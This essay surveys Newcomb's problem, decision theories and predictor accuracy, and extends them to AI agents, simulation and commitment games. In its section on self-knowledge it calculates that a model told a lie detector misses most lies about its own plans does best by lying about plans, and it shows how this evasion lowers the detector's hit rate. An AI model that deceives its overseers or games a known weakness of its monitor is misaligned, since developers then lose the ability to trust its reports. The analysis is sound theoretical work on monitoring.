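Eells and Ahmed both dismissed this possibility. Ahmed argued that a realistic lesion would also increase smoking among people who know nothing of its link with cancer, and they would make the same choice under EDT as under CDT. Neal replies that we can just as easily imagine a case where everybody knows of the link. Eells thought that the lesion could not influence which decision rule a rational person uses. That holds only if nobody makes a mistake about decision theory, which seems unlikely given the long dispute over Newcomb's problem.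 If everyone were perfectly rational, they would also all choose the same way, and predicting their choices would be trivial.

These replies limit the defence without refuting it. It works against a predictor that relies on facts the agent already has, such as its desires or its demographic group. It fails against a predictor that can anticipate where the agent's reasoning will end. Neal recommends two-boxing against a predictor that uses categories in either case, but on causal grounds. He suspects that people approve of Susan's smoking because they reason causally, and that the tickle defence came afterwards. (He reaches a different verdict when the predictor simulates the participant's thoughts.)

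### AI systems that know themselves or their detectors

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) applies the tickle defence to AI agents and lists two conditions under which it fails. The agent may lack a good enough model of itself to introspect, or it may see itself as one of a class of agents that decide in a similar way. Copies of a language model form such a class, so an AI that follows EDT could understand its desires very well and still treat its choice as evidence of what its copies do.

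Self-knowledge can't help an EDT agent in another version of the smoking problem, where an honest, all-knowing predictor tells the agent that either it has the lesion and will smoke, or it doesn't have the lesion and won't smoke. Even an agent that knows itself perfectly will still abstain.

In other cases, a forecast fails to deter a model because the model knows enough about itself to work out how it will be treated. Suppose a developer decides how tightly to restrict each model based only on how it was trained. Models with a risky training history misbehave more often, so forecasts based on that history have a good record. But a model that knows its own history and the developer's policy already knows how tightly it will be restricted. Its conduct gives it no further evidence about the restrictions, so EDT gives it no more reason than CDT does to behave well in order to get lighter ones.

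Knowledge of a detector's method matters even when the detector responds to the act itself and the decision theories agree. Take the detector with a 73% hit rate and a 1% false alarm rate, and suppose that the hit rate is an average. Two-thirds of the model's lies are about facts, and the detector catches 95% of them. One-third are about the model's own plans, and it catches only 29% of those. With a gain of 10 points and a penalty of 20,

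- lying about facts is worth 10 − 0.95 × 20 = −9 points
- lying about plans is worth 10 − 0.29 × 20 = 4.2 points
- honesty is worth −0.2 points in both cases

If an AI is given only the detector's average accuracy, its best strategy is never to lie. But if it is also told that the detector is worse at catching lies about plans than lies about facts, its best strategy is to lie about its plans and be honest about facts.

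### When announcing the accuracy changes it

Participants in Newcomb's problem have to know how accurate the predictor is, but telling them may change what they do and so make the figure wrong. In Neal's example, people told that the predictor is 70% accurate might behave in a way that limits its accuracy to 65%. If told 65%, they might behave in a way that limits it to 60%, and so on, until the only figure that remains true once announced is 50%.

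Neal proposes finding a stable accuracy figure by trial and error. The predictor's organisers convince a sample of people that the accuracy is R, watch what each group does, and work out whether forecasts based on those choices could reach R. If they couldn't, the organisers try a smaller figure on new people. Everyone in the trials hears a false claim backed by faked evidence. Once the organisers find an R that forecasts can reach when people believe it, they can truthfully tell later participants that figure.

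Neal expects that such a figure exists above 0.5005, though this is an empirical question. People who believe the predictor is less accurate will probably take both boxes more often, but this needn't make them much harder to predict. The two-group example supports his view. If one-boxing fell to a fifth of its former rate in both groups, from 5% and 55% to 1% and 11%, the best equal accuracy would fall only from 0.770 to about 0.754.

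A lie detector's hit rate may be less stable, because a model can change which lies it tells. In the example above, developers measured a hit rate of 73% on a mix of lies about facts and lies about plans. If the model learns which lies the detector usually misses and lies only about its plans, the hit rate on the lies it tells falls to 29%, even though the detector hasn't changed.

### Is accuracy irrelevant?

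Wolpert and Benford argue in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010) that the predictor's accuracy has no bearing on the paradox. In their view, one-boxers and two-boxers describe different games. One-boxers assume that the predictor fixes the probability of each forecast given each choice, and the person then fixes the probability of each choice. Two-boxers assume that the predictor fixes the probability of each forecast, and the person can then choose independently of the forecast.

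The two descriptions can't both be true if the predictor is better than chance and the person might make either choice. Suppose someone is equally likely to take one box or two, and the predictor is 90% accurate for each choice. When the forecast is one-boxing, this person takes one box 90% of the time. If their choice were independent of the forecast, they would take one box only 50% of the time. The same conflict arises at 51% accuracy, which is why Wolpert and Benford call perfect prediction "a red herring". They conclude that the paradox disappears once we specify which game is being played.

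There is still a break-even accuracy. In a longer version, *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2018), the one-boxer's calculation recommends one box only if the predictor is accurate enough. The claim is that whether the two descriptions conflict does not depend on the predictor's accuracy.

Neal answers that the second description leaves out the defining feature of Newcomb's problem, that the predictor has some skill. Two-boxers can accept this correlation between choices and forecasts while holding that neither causes the other.

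With the equal-accuracy method, 37% of the people who face a full box take only that box, compared with 5% of those who face an empty one. This correlation comes entirely from which of the two groups people belong to, and no one's choice affects what is in the box. A participant who doesn't know their group can calculate the value of each choice in two ways. CDT uses the 31% chance that the box is full before any choice, which makes one-boxing worth $311,000 and two-boxing $312,000. EDT uses the chance that the box is full given each choice, which is 77% for one-boxing and 23% for two-boxing, so their values are $770,000 and $231,000. Both calculations are for the same game, so specifying it more carefully would not settle which one the participant should use.

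## Whether the method of prediction matters

Two predictors can have the same track record but use different methods. Suppose one tests each participant for a gene that usually goes with two-boxing, and the other runs a detailed simulation of the participant to see what they choose. Both are right 99.9% of the time, for one-boxers and two-boxers alike. Should a participant treat them differently?

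Participants who follow EDT and don't know whether they have the gene should take one box in both cases, because the correlation is equally strong. Those who follow CDT should take both boxes in either case if they are certain their choice can't affect what is in the box.

FDT recommends a different choice in each case because it relies on subjunctive dependence. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) uses this term for the link between systems that compute the same function, like the two calculators. The simulation computes the participant's decision function, so the participant should take one box. The gene only inclines people toward one choice or the other, so the participant should take both boxes, just as Susan should smoke in the lesion problem.

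### The dominance argument

The dominance argument for two-boxing is that it pays $1,000 more whichever forecast the predictor made. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* shows that this argument depends on how we divide up the possibilities. The columns could instead be about whether the forecast is right:

| | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
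| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither choice is now better in both columns, and if the first column is 90% likely, one-boxing looks far better.

Two-boxers can reply that dominance reasoning works only when the participant's choice has no effect on which column is the actual one. The choice doesn't affect the forecast, which the predictor made earlier, but it does determine whether the forecast is right.

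Nozick supported the causal view with a case much like the smoking lesion. Joe's father is either Tom or Stu. Stu died of an inheritable disease genetically linked to a liking for academic life. Joe would rather be an academic than an athlete, but becoming an athlete would be evidence that Tom is his father. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose a career on that basis.

Some two-boxers don't rely on dominance. Spencer and Wells's *Why Take Both Boxes?* argues that the causal dominance principle is false and offers counterexamples. It still defends two-boxing, but with a principle that links rational choice to guidance and to maximizing actual value.

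The dominance argument also requires participants to be sure that they can't influence what is in the box. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* describes an opaque box on a distant stage, a thumping noise underneath, and a predictor who also works as a stage magician. Let c be the probability that the choice controls the contents. One-boxing is then better by c × $1,000,000 − $1,000, so even a CDT agent should take one box if c is above 0.001.

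A predictor's perfect record doesn't show why its predictions are right. Nozick was a two-boxer, but he found the case for taking one box compelling if the predictor is never wrong. The essay's counterexample is a predictor who never puts $1 million in the box because he doesn't have it. An assistant tells every participant this, so they all take both boxes and the predictor is right every time. Taking only one box would forfeit $1,000, even though the predictor has never been wrong.

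### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers mostly leave with the million, and they have a well-known taunt for people who think two-boxing is rational: "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Two-boxers answer that every one-boxer could have had $1,000 more. A friend who could see into the opaque box would want the participant to take both boxes, whether or not the million was inside.

Neal applies the taunt to the smoking lesion problem, where a healthy non-smoker could ask a smoker with cancer, "If you're so smart, why are ya dying?" The smoker can reply that the lesion caused the cancer and that quitting would only have meant losing a pleasure. A two-boxer who finds an empty box can similarly say that the predictor penalized them for something they couldn't change by the time they chose.

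Neal then removes individual forecasts. In his impersonal version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills everyone's opaque box if most people in the population are one-boxers, and nobody's otherwise. Participants know that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, but not which. If they see themselves as typical and initially think both shares equally likely, then after choosing one box they should think it 80% likely that most people are one-boxers. EDT therefore values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000.

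Yet if anyone in this population gets the million, everyone does, and the two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers. Neal concludes that the taunt fails here and that participants should take both boxes. The predictor treats everyone within a population alike, so its J is 0 in either population. A participant's choice is evidence only about which population they belong to.

A one-boxer can still reply that the average across populations matters. Across many populations, with half of each kind, the average one-boxer gets $800,000 and the average two-boxer $201,000, even though two-boxers do better within every population. Neal thinks the comparison within a population is the right one, because a participant's choice can't move them to another population. He gives the same reason for two-boxing against a predictor that uses categories.

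The philosopher John Pollock argued for two-boxing by imagining that participants could take a genetic test before choosing. After seeing the result, they should take both boxes whichever variant of the gene they have. Pollock inferred that they should also take both without the test. Ahmed replied that these are different problems, because the choice is evidence of what is in the box only if the participant hasn't seen the test result. Assuming that this difference doesn't matter would mean assuming that EDT is wrong.

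CDT also has difficulty with good track records. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) describes a predictor that runs its forecasting program before the agent chooses and again afterwards, then looks at the choice. A CDT agent expects the two runs to agree with each other, but it can't learn to expect them to agree with its own choice, however often it sees them do so. The essay cites Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), who devised a bet against a reliable predictor that CDT tells an agent to accept, even though agents who accept it end up poorer on average.

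### When the participant may be the simulation

So far, CDT agents have had no reason to care how the forecast was made, as long as they were sure their choice could not affect it. Neal argues that a simulation can make them unsure of this. He thinks a predictor could reach an accuracy like 99.99% only by simulating each participant's thoughts in detail, because a choice may depend on whether the participant remembers a particular thing or a pencil breaks during a calculation.

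Neal assumes functionalism, the view that consciousness depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. A detailed enough simulation of the participant would then be conscious, with thoughts just like the participant's. Anyone deciding which boxes to take would have to consider that they might be the simulation. Lewis called simulation "the potentially predictive process par excellence" in 1979, but Neal finds it strange that Lewis and others showed no awareness of this consequence.

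If the person deliberating is the real participant, the box is already full or empty, and one-boxing costs $1,000. If they are the simulation, their choice comes before the predictor fills the box, and one-boxing causes the real participant to get $1 million. CDT counts this effect because it is ordinary causation.

Let K be the small prize, M the large one, and c the probability of being the simulation. One-boxing is better on average when

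c × M − (1 − c) × K > 0

which means that c must exceed K/(M + K). With the standard prizes, this is 1,000/1,001,000, or just under 0.001. Neal sets c at one half, which makes one-boxing better by $499,500. With prizes of $1 and $10, the threshold rises to 1/11, or about 9%.

The predictor's accuracy doesn't appear in this condition because a simulation's choice determines what is in the box, even if the real participant later chooses differently. But accuracy matters if errors arise after the simulation has chosen, as with the careless assistant Neal mentions, who sometimes fills the boxes wrongly. If the simulation is perfect and the assistant follows its choice with probability R, the simulation's one-boxing raises the chance of a full box by 2R − 1, which is J. When c is one half, one-boxing is better if J × M exceeds K. A CDT agent then switches to one-boxing at an accuracy of 0.5005,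 the same accuracy at which an EDT agent switches in the ordinary problem.

The argument assumes that the simulation cares about the real participant's payoff. The simulation can't spend the money, and the predictor will probably shut it down soon after it chooses. If an agent didn't care what happened in the case where it was the simulation, it should choose as though it were the real participant, and EDT and CDT would disagree as usual. Neal thinks it would be bizarre not to care, since the simulation has nearly the same thoughts as the real participant and is never sure that it isn't that person. A little concern is also enough. With c at one half, the simulation only has to value the real participant's money more than a thousandth as much as it would value its own.

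Doubting functionalism does little to justify two-boxing. If simulations have no experiences, a conscious participant can be sure of being real, and Neal would treat the simulation like any other statistical method. But suppose a participant thinks there is a 1% chance that the simulation is conscious, and that if it is, they are equally likely to be the simulation or the real person. Their probability of being the simulation is then 0.5%, five times the threshold.

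CDT and EDT both recommend one-boxing in Neal's scenario, so the case can't show which theory is right. Neal uses it to weaken an argument for EDT. People who are drawn to one-boxing against an almost perfect predictor may be imagining the one kind of predictor against which CDT also recommends one-boxing.

| With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000 | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene test, result unknown to the participant | One box if J > 0.001 | Both boxes | Both boxes |
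| Simulation, participant sure of being real | One box if J > 0.001 | Both boxes | One box if J > 0.001 |
| Accurate simulation, participant unsure of being real | One box | One box if c > 0.001 | One box |

### Several unreliable simulations

A predictor that can't measure a brain exactly might run several simulations with some random variation and predict the majority's choice. Neal works out what participants should do if they know there are three simulations and can choose at random.

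If the real participant and all three simulations always take one box, the payoff is $1,000,000. But then no single simulation can change the forecast, because the other two are a majority without it. Anyone who is sure that the others will take one box should therefore take both. If they all reason this way, the opaque box will be empty.

The best policy is to take one box with some probability p just below 1. A participant has a 3/4 chance of being one of the simulations, and its choice matters only when the other two disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Taking one box and taking both are equally good when

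3/4 × 2p(1 − p) × M = 1/4 × K

With the standard prizes, the best p is about 0.99983, which means taking both boxes about once in 6,000 choices. This adds about 17 cents to the average payoff from the clear box and costs about 8 cents from occasionally missing the million, so the net gain is about 8 cents. The gain is larger when the prizes are closer together. If the clear box held $500,000, the best policy would be to take both boxes about 9% of the time, for an average gain of about $22,000.

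Neal thinks the result counts against a common intuition behind one-boxing, that the participant and the simulations are one person who can only choose one way. If that were true, randomising could not help.

### Copying a person and copying a program

Nobody can make a perfect copy of a human participant, because the "no cloning" theorem of quantum physics rules out duplicating a physical state exactly without disturbing the original. A rougher copy might be enough if thinking depends only on coarse features of the brain, but nobody knows whether it does. Neal suspects that a rough copy could be conscious and very similar to the participant, but that some people's copies would still have a significant chance of choosing differently from them.

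An AI running on an ordinary digital computer doesn't have this protection, because such a computer is designed so that its state can be copied. A predictor could copy the AI and its artificial surroundings, run the copy on a faster machine, and know the choice before the original makes it. The prediction would be perfect as long as no outside input, such as live video, reached only one of them. Random word choice wouldn't prevent this, because the predictor could also copy the state of the random number generator.

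Neal doesn't assume that his advice to humans carries over to an AI. Two identical programs in identical surroundings might be two conscious beings or only one. He asks how many there are when a computer performs every operation twice to catch hardware errors, or when two runs differ only in some barely perceptible colours. If there is only one being, it can't meaningfully ask whether it is the original or the copy. FDT doesn't require us to count the beings, because the same function produces both outputs either way.

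The assumption about caring may also fail for an AI. An AI that wants some result in the outside world has a reason to help the original even if it is the copy. One that cares only about its reward in the current session has no such reason, so under CDT it should ignore the possibility that it is the copy.

### MacAskill's objection to functional decision theory

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) objects to how much the advice of functional decision theory (FDT) depends on the way the predictor works. FDT has few supporters among academic philosophers. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz published his referee report on a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares. He had recommended major revisions, but the journal's editors rejected the paper.

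MacAskill points out that a predictor can beat chance without running anything like the participant's algorithm. For example, the predictor might ask only about nationality, if Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. FDT would then recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks most possible predictors are like this, so FDT would recommend two-boxing in most versions of the problem that was supposed to motivate it. Abram Demski, a defender of FDT who commented on a draft, suggested accepting this result. MacAskill replies that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor was running a simulation.

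MacAskill's next objection is about sudden changes in FDT's advice. Suppose a physical process, like the smoking lesion, makes people take one box and also causes the opaque box to be full. The link between the choice and the money is a mere statistical regularity, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose the process causes the box to be full because someone examines it, works out that the participant will take one box, and puts the money in. FDT would presumably now recommend taking one box. We can imagine a long series of cases between these two, in which the person examining the process understands less and less of what they are doing. Somewhere in the series, a tiny change must flip FDT's advice, and he finds it implausible that so small a change could matter.

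One reply is that every theory with a threshold has a point where its advice flips. EDT's advice, for example, flips when the predictor's accuracy passes 0.5005. But near that point the two choices are worth almost the same, whereas in MacAskill's series the advantage of one-boxing could jump from −$1,000 to $999,000 in a single step.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* offers a version of FDT that can avoid this jump. The agent starts with CDT's recommendation, then looks for processes that match its own decision process and that it could benefit from treating as linked to its choice. It tests each possible match by ordinary means, such as checking a predictor's record with randomised trials to make sure the predictor isn't just detecting a gene. It then weights each match by the probability p that the match is real.

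In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is then better when p × M exceeds K, so p must be above 0.001. If the predictor gradually becomes more like a simulation, p also rises gradually, and the recommended choice changes at the point where both choices are equally good. This works as long as the agent is unsure how the predictor operates. An agent that knew every physical detail would still face MacAskill's jump, unless processes can match each other to varying degrees.

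The essay accepts that the advice may flip more than once as predictors improve:

- Against a predictor that uses only nationality, the agent should take both boxes.
- Against a perceptive human with a good gut sense, it should usually take both.
- Against a true simulator, it should take one.
- If the agent can tell whether it is inside the simulation, it should take one box there and both in reality.

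The advice about the perceptive human is hard to reconcile with the formula. Under the formula, with the standard prizes, an agent should take both boxes only if it is at least 99.9% sure that the human's judgement doesn't follow the agent's decision process.

MacAskill also doubts that there is any fact about whether two systems run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none and omits it wherever ours shows one. The two calculators compute the same thing if the sign's meaning is reversed there, but different things if it means what it means to us. The pragmatic version avoids this question by counting two processes as equivalent if the agent can find a usable translation between them, which here is to flip the sign. The drawback is that two agents in the same situation may rightly choose differently because one finds a translation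 that the other misses.

One of MacAskill's cases concerns a predictor's rare mistakes. A person must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn them to death if they take it, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor simulated the person long ago and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation chose the right box. A note from the predictor confirms this. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion times.

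CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends taking the bomb, because people with that policy almost never find a bomb there. The policy is better on average if the error rate multiplied by the cost of dying is less than $100. For someone who would pay $10 billion to avoid this death, the predictor must err less than once in 100 million predictions. MacAskill thinks that accuracy should stop mattering once the person can see the bomb. In a comment on MacAskill's essay, Demski replied that the description implies other possible outcomes without a bomb, and that we should judge the choice across all the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

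### Nozick's two positions

In 1969, Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor's accuracy was 0.6, and he thought opinions would differ only if the predictor was almost certain to be right. By 1993, in *The Nature of Rationality*, he had concluded that absolute confidence in any single principle of choice would be unreasonable. A person with such confidence in dominance would take both boxes even if the clear one held only a dollar, or, if the principle was EDT's calculation, would leave the clear box even if it held almost a million.

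According to *Evolution in Action*, Reason's review of the book, his solution was to adopt a little of each theory. An agent can do this by scoring each act under both theories and averaging the scores, with weight w on EDT and 1 − w on CDT.

- Under CDT, one-boxing is worth K less than two-boxing.
- Under EDT, one-boxing is worth J × M − K more than two-boxing.

The weighted average favors one-boxing by w × J × M − K, so the agent should take one box when

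J > K/(w × M)

With EDT alone, w is 1 and the required J is 0.001. Equal weights double the required J to 0.002. Since J is 2R − 1, the break-even accuracy rises only from 0.5005 to 0.501.

Nozick's earlier presumption is therefore hard to reconcile with giving both theories serious weight. At an accuracy of 0.6, J is 0.2, and an agent that takes both boxes must give EDT a weight of at most 0.005. If the weight is 0.001 or less, not even a perfect predictor would make one-boxing the better choice. An agent that two-boxes at 0.6 but one-boxes against a nearly perfect predictor would need a weight between 0.001 and 0.005.

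This changes when the prizes are closer together. With prizes of $1 and $10, giving the theories equal weight raises the threshold from 0.55 to 0.6. If the small prize is at least half the large one, an agent that weights the theories equally has no reason to give up the small prize, however accurate the predictor is.

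## When the predictor is a player with its own aims

Newcomb's predictor follows a fixed rule and has nothing at stake, whereas a driver in the desert, a business partner or an AI developer has something to gain or lose. They choose whether to examine the agent, how closely, and how to react, and the agent can anticipate those choices. An accuracy high enough to change the agent's best strategy against a fixed rule may therefore be too low to change it against them.

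Weber (2016), in *A Robust Resolution of Newcomb's Paradox*, turns Newcomb's problem into a game by giving the predictor payoffs. He looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing only their own. If the agent is risk-neutral, the predictor always forecasts correctly in equilibrium, so accuracy can't determine the agent's choice. The agent takes one box only if it is confident enough about the order in which it and the predictor move.

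### Gauthier's translucent agents

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that people who care only about their own interests can still have reason to keep agreements. He compared two dispositions in a prisoner's dilemma. A straightforward maximiser does whatever is best for itself given the other player's choice, so it always defects. A constrained maximiser cooperates with anyone it takes to be another constrained maximiser, even when it could gain by betraying them, and defects against everyone else.

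Constrained maximisers would cooperate with each other and shut everyone else out if everybody could read dispositions perfectly, but constraint would only be a handicap if nobody could read them at all. Gauthier supposed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their disposition better than chance but not with certainty. As Koons (1994) puts the argument, being a constrained maximiser makes others more likely to take you for one, which gives you more chances to benefit from cooperation.

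Suppose a player gets 3 points for exploiting a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 when exploited. (These are Gauthier's figures multiplied by three.) A share r of the population is constrained. Two constrained players recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. A straightforward player fools and exploits a constrained one with probability q. Every other meeting ends in mutual defection. On average,

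- a constrained player gets 1 + r × p − (1 − r) × q
- a straightforward player gets 1 + 2 × r × q

and constraint is the better disposition when

p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/r

If half the population is constrained, the ratio must exceed 3. Constrained players who recognise each other 60% of the time, for example, must be fooled in fewer than 20% of their meetings with defectors. If only a tenth of the population is constrained, the ratio must exceed 11, because constrained players rarely meet each other and often meet defectors who can exploit them. Even when nearly everyone is constrained, the ratio must exceed 2.

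Gauthier's model leaves out one kind of mistake. A constrained player may recognise another and cooperate, only for the other to misjudge them and defect. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds this accidental exploitation to the model. A simple way to do so is to let each constrained player judge every opponent correctly with probability R, independently of what the opponent concludes. Constrained players then average r + R points and straightforward players average 1 + 2r(1 − R), so constraint is better when

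R > (1 + r)/(1 + 2r)

This is 75% when half the population is constrained, which is also what the rule behind the 5/7 threshold gives for these payoffs. It rises to about 92% when a tenth is constrained.

Franssen still thinks the argument fails to show that constraint is a rational strategic choice. The argument may apply only to a single rational actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. Gauthier treats q as fixed, but defectors benefit from a higher q and would try to raise it by learning to look trustworthy. If they doubled it from 20% to 40%, constrained players would have to recognise each other more than 100% of the time.

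### Intentions that leak

Gauthier's players reveal what kind of person they are. *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2014) is about players who may reveal a change of plan. A player who intended to cooperate but decides to defect might look guilty, and the other player might notice and defect too.

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates loses c and the other player gains b. Suppose the first player thinks the second will cooperate with probability β, but that if the first switches to defecting, the second will notice with probability α and defect too.

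- Cooperating is worth β × b − c.
- Defecting is worth (1 − α) × β × b, since the other player now cooperates less often.

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when α × β ≥ c/b. This is the earlier condition on J, since α × β is how much defecting raises the chance that the other player defects, which is the discrimination J, and c/b is the stake ratio. If the player thinks the other is 60% likely to cooperate and the benefit is ten times the cost, the chance of a leak must be at least one in six. If the benefit is only twice the cost, it must be at least five in six.

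Adding players can lower or raise the threshold. In a public goods game, each dollar that a player contributes returns some fraction of a dollar to every player. If that fraction is one half, α × β must be 1 for contributing to be rational with two players, but only 0.1 with eleven, because a defection can discourage more people from contributing. In price competition, more players raise the threshold, because one seller who undercuts the rest takes the whole market. Suppose the lowest possible price is a tenth of the highest, and a seller thinks each rival is 80% likely to charge the highest. With twelve or more sellers, charging the highest price is irrational even if the others would certainly notice a defection.

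Capraro and Halpern use the model to explain a finding by Shafir and Tversky. 90% of people defected when they knew what the other player had chosen, but only 63% did when they didn't know. Once a player knows the other's choice, a leak can't change it, so the model predicts defection.

The evidence for the model is indirect. Laboratory players usually sit at computers and can't see each other, so nothing leaks. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people bring their beliefs about leaks with them from everyday life, but at the time nobody had measured those beliefs. They also acknowledge that a rival theory, in which players care about total welfare and the worst-off player, predicts the same patterns in these games.

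Translucency also does not make every outcome stable. The later version, *Translucent Players* (2016), points out that one player cooperating while the other defects is still not an equilibrium. The cooperator is already getting the worst payoff, so a leaked plan to defect could not leave them worse off.

### Bagwell's result: a little noise can destroy a commitment

An observer with its own aims must also decide whether to believe what it sees. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, studied a leader who moves first and a follower who sees the leader's move imperfectly. He found that even slight noise eliminates the advantage of moving first.

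*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) uses a small game of this kind, based on two firms choosing how much to produce. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first, in German marks.

| | Follower gives way | Follower holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| Leader commits to high output | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader keeps normal output | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The leader gets 1.60 marks more from normal output whatever the follower does. But the follower does best by giving way if the leader chooses high output and holding firm if the leader chooses normal output. So if the follower sees the leader's choice perfectly, the leader should commit to high output and get 4.80 marks instead of 3.20.

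Suppose the follower gets a signal that is sometimes wrong. If the follower always acted on it, the leader would give up 1.60 marks by committing, in return for a better chance of gaining 3.20. The stake ratio is 0.5, so committing would raise the leader's expected earnings whenever the signal was more than 75% accurate.

A rational follower, however, doesn't always act on the signal. If the follower is certain that the leader has committed, any signal of normal output must be an error, and the follower should give way whatever the signal. But then the leader should switch to normal output and collect 6.40. The commitment therefore fails at 99.99% accuracy as well as at 80%. In pure strategies, where neither player randomises, the only equilibrium is for the leader to keep normal output and the follower to hold firm.

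Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that this result depends on ruling out mixed strategies, in which players randomise. Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium that is close to the outcome under perfect observation when the noise is small. With a signal that is 90% accurate, it works like this in Huck and Müller's game:

- The leader commits 90% of the time.
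- A signal of normal output is now as likely to be false (90% × 10%) as true (10% × 90%), so the follower is indifferent about how to respond.
- The follower always gives way after a signal of high output, and does so 37.5% of the time after a signal of normal output.

The follower then gives way to 93.75% of commitments and 43.75% of normal outputs. The difference, 0.5, equals the stake ratio, so the leader is also indifferent and has no reason to stop randomising. The leader averages 4.60 marks, most of what it would get under perfect observation.

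The follower sometimes ignores the signal, which lowers its effective discrimination to the leader's break-even point. This is possible only if the signal is at least 75% accurate, so the threshold for a fixed rule is also the minimum for the mixed equilibrium. But a signal above the threshold no longer guarantees that the leader will commit, because the equilibrium without commitment still exists. Van Damme and Hurkens's proposed theory for choosing between equilibria selects the one with commitment.

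Huck and Müller tested the two predictions on economics students, who drew numbered chips from an urn to decide whether each signal would be false. With 1% noise, 13 of 20 leaders committed in the first round and 19 of 20 in the fifth. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14 of 20, and in a separate session with 11 leaders it rose from 3 in the first round to 9 in the tenth. Play looked much like Bagwell's equilibrium only in the first rounds with 10% noise. Followers who saw a signal of high output mostly believed it and gave way, holding firm in only 16 of 212 cases, and leaders learned to count on this. The experiment is weaker evidence that players randomise as van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium requires, because experienced followers rarely saw the other signal.

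Adding more players doesn't remove the possibility of commitment. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger 1996) shows that, unless the payoffs coincide in special ways, a slightly noisy game always has an equilibrium close to some equilibrium of the game without noise. But like noise, a small loss from observing the leader's move can undermine commitment. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy 2013) finds that in many standard games, if observing the move even slightly reduces the follower's payoff, equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the move were invisible.

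### Paying to simulate an AI

Costly observation is more useful when the obstacle is a lack of trust. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) imagine that Alice has $100,000 in savings and is thinking of letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage it. If the AI cooperates, it earns $50,000, which Alice and Bobble share equally. But Bobble might have instructed it to take the whole $150,000. Alice expects this and leaves her money in the bank, so neither of them gains anything.

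Bobble then shares some of the AI's source code. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to simulate the AI and learn exactly what it will do. The AI either doesn't know whether she has simulated it or can't react. If Alice always simulated it, Bobble would never cheat, and she would be wasting her $7,000. If she never did, Bobble would always cheat. In the equilibrium with cooperation, both therefore randomise:

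- Bobble gets $25,000 by cooperating and $150,000 by cheating an Alice who hasn't checked. These are equally good on average if Alice trusts blindly one time in six, so she simulates the AI five times in six.
- A simulation costs Alice $7,000 and saves her $100,000 if Bobble is cheating. It is worth exactly its price if Bobble cheats 7% of the time.

How often Bobble cheats and how often Alice checks each depend on what the other player stands to gain or lose, as in the inspection games economists use to study arms control and tax audits. The effort of simulation falls on Alice, so it determines how often Bobble cheats but doesn't affect how often she checks.

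| Cost of simulation | Alice simulates | Bobble cheats | Alice's average gain | Bobble's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 5 times in 6 | 1% | $23,750 | $25,000 |
| $7,000 | 5 times in 6 | 7% | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| $15,000 | 5 times in 6 | 15% | $6,250 | $25,000 |
| Over $20,000 | Never | No deal | $0 | $0 |

The equilibrium in which Alice keeps her money in the bank also survives at $7,000, so making simulation available permits trust without guaranteeing it.

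Kovařík and colleagues assume that simulation is perfectly reliable, but the same algebra can be used to work out how accurate it has to be. Suppose simulation never gives a false alarm but detects cheating only 90% of the time. Alice must then simulate about 93% of the time to keep Bobble indifferent, and Bobble cheats about 7.8% of the time. If the detection rate is below five in six, Bobble prefers to cheat even when Alice simulates every time, so no deal is possible.

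### When simulation makes things worse

Kovařík and colleagues prove that if mistrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, simulation allows an equilibrium that is better for both players, provided that simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount. The proof excludes cases where the simulator is indifferent between options but the other player is not. In other games, simulation can hurt either player or both.

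When one player's gain is the other's loss, simulation can only help the player who uses it. If Alice wins a dollar by guessing Bob's number, Bob wants simulating him to be as expensive as possible.

Simulation can also hurt the player who uses it. In the next game, the simulator picks the row and gets the first payoff:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

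The column player does better with Left whatever the simulator does, so without simulation, the simulator picks Down and gets 2. But if the column player expects to be simulated, they can choose Right, knowing that the simulator will see this and respond with Up. The column player then gets 2 instead of 1, and the simulator gets 1 instead of 2. In Huck and Müller's game, seeing the leader's move perfectly also hurts the follower, cutting their payoff from 4.80 to 2.40.

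Simulation hurts both players if their cooperation depends on keeping a secret. Suppose two people can start a business that earns each of them 100 points, and one will protect their share with a four-letter password. The other would not risk jail by guessing the password, since a guess has a 1 in 456,976 chance of being right. But if they can simulate their partner choosing the password for less than the 100 points they would gain by stealing, they will steal the share. The partner foresees this and refuses to start the business.

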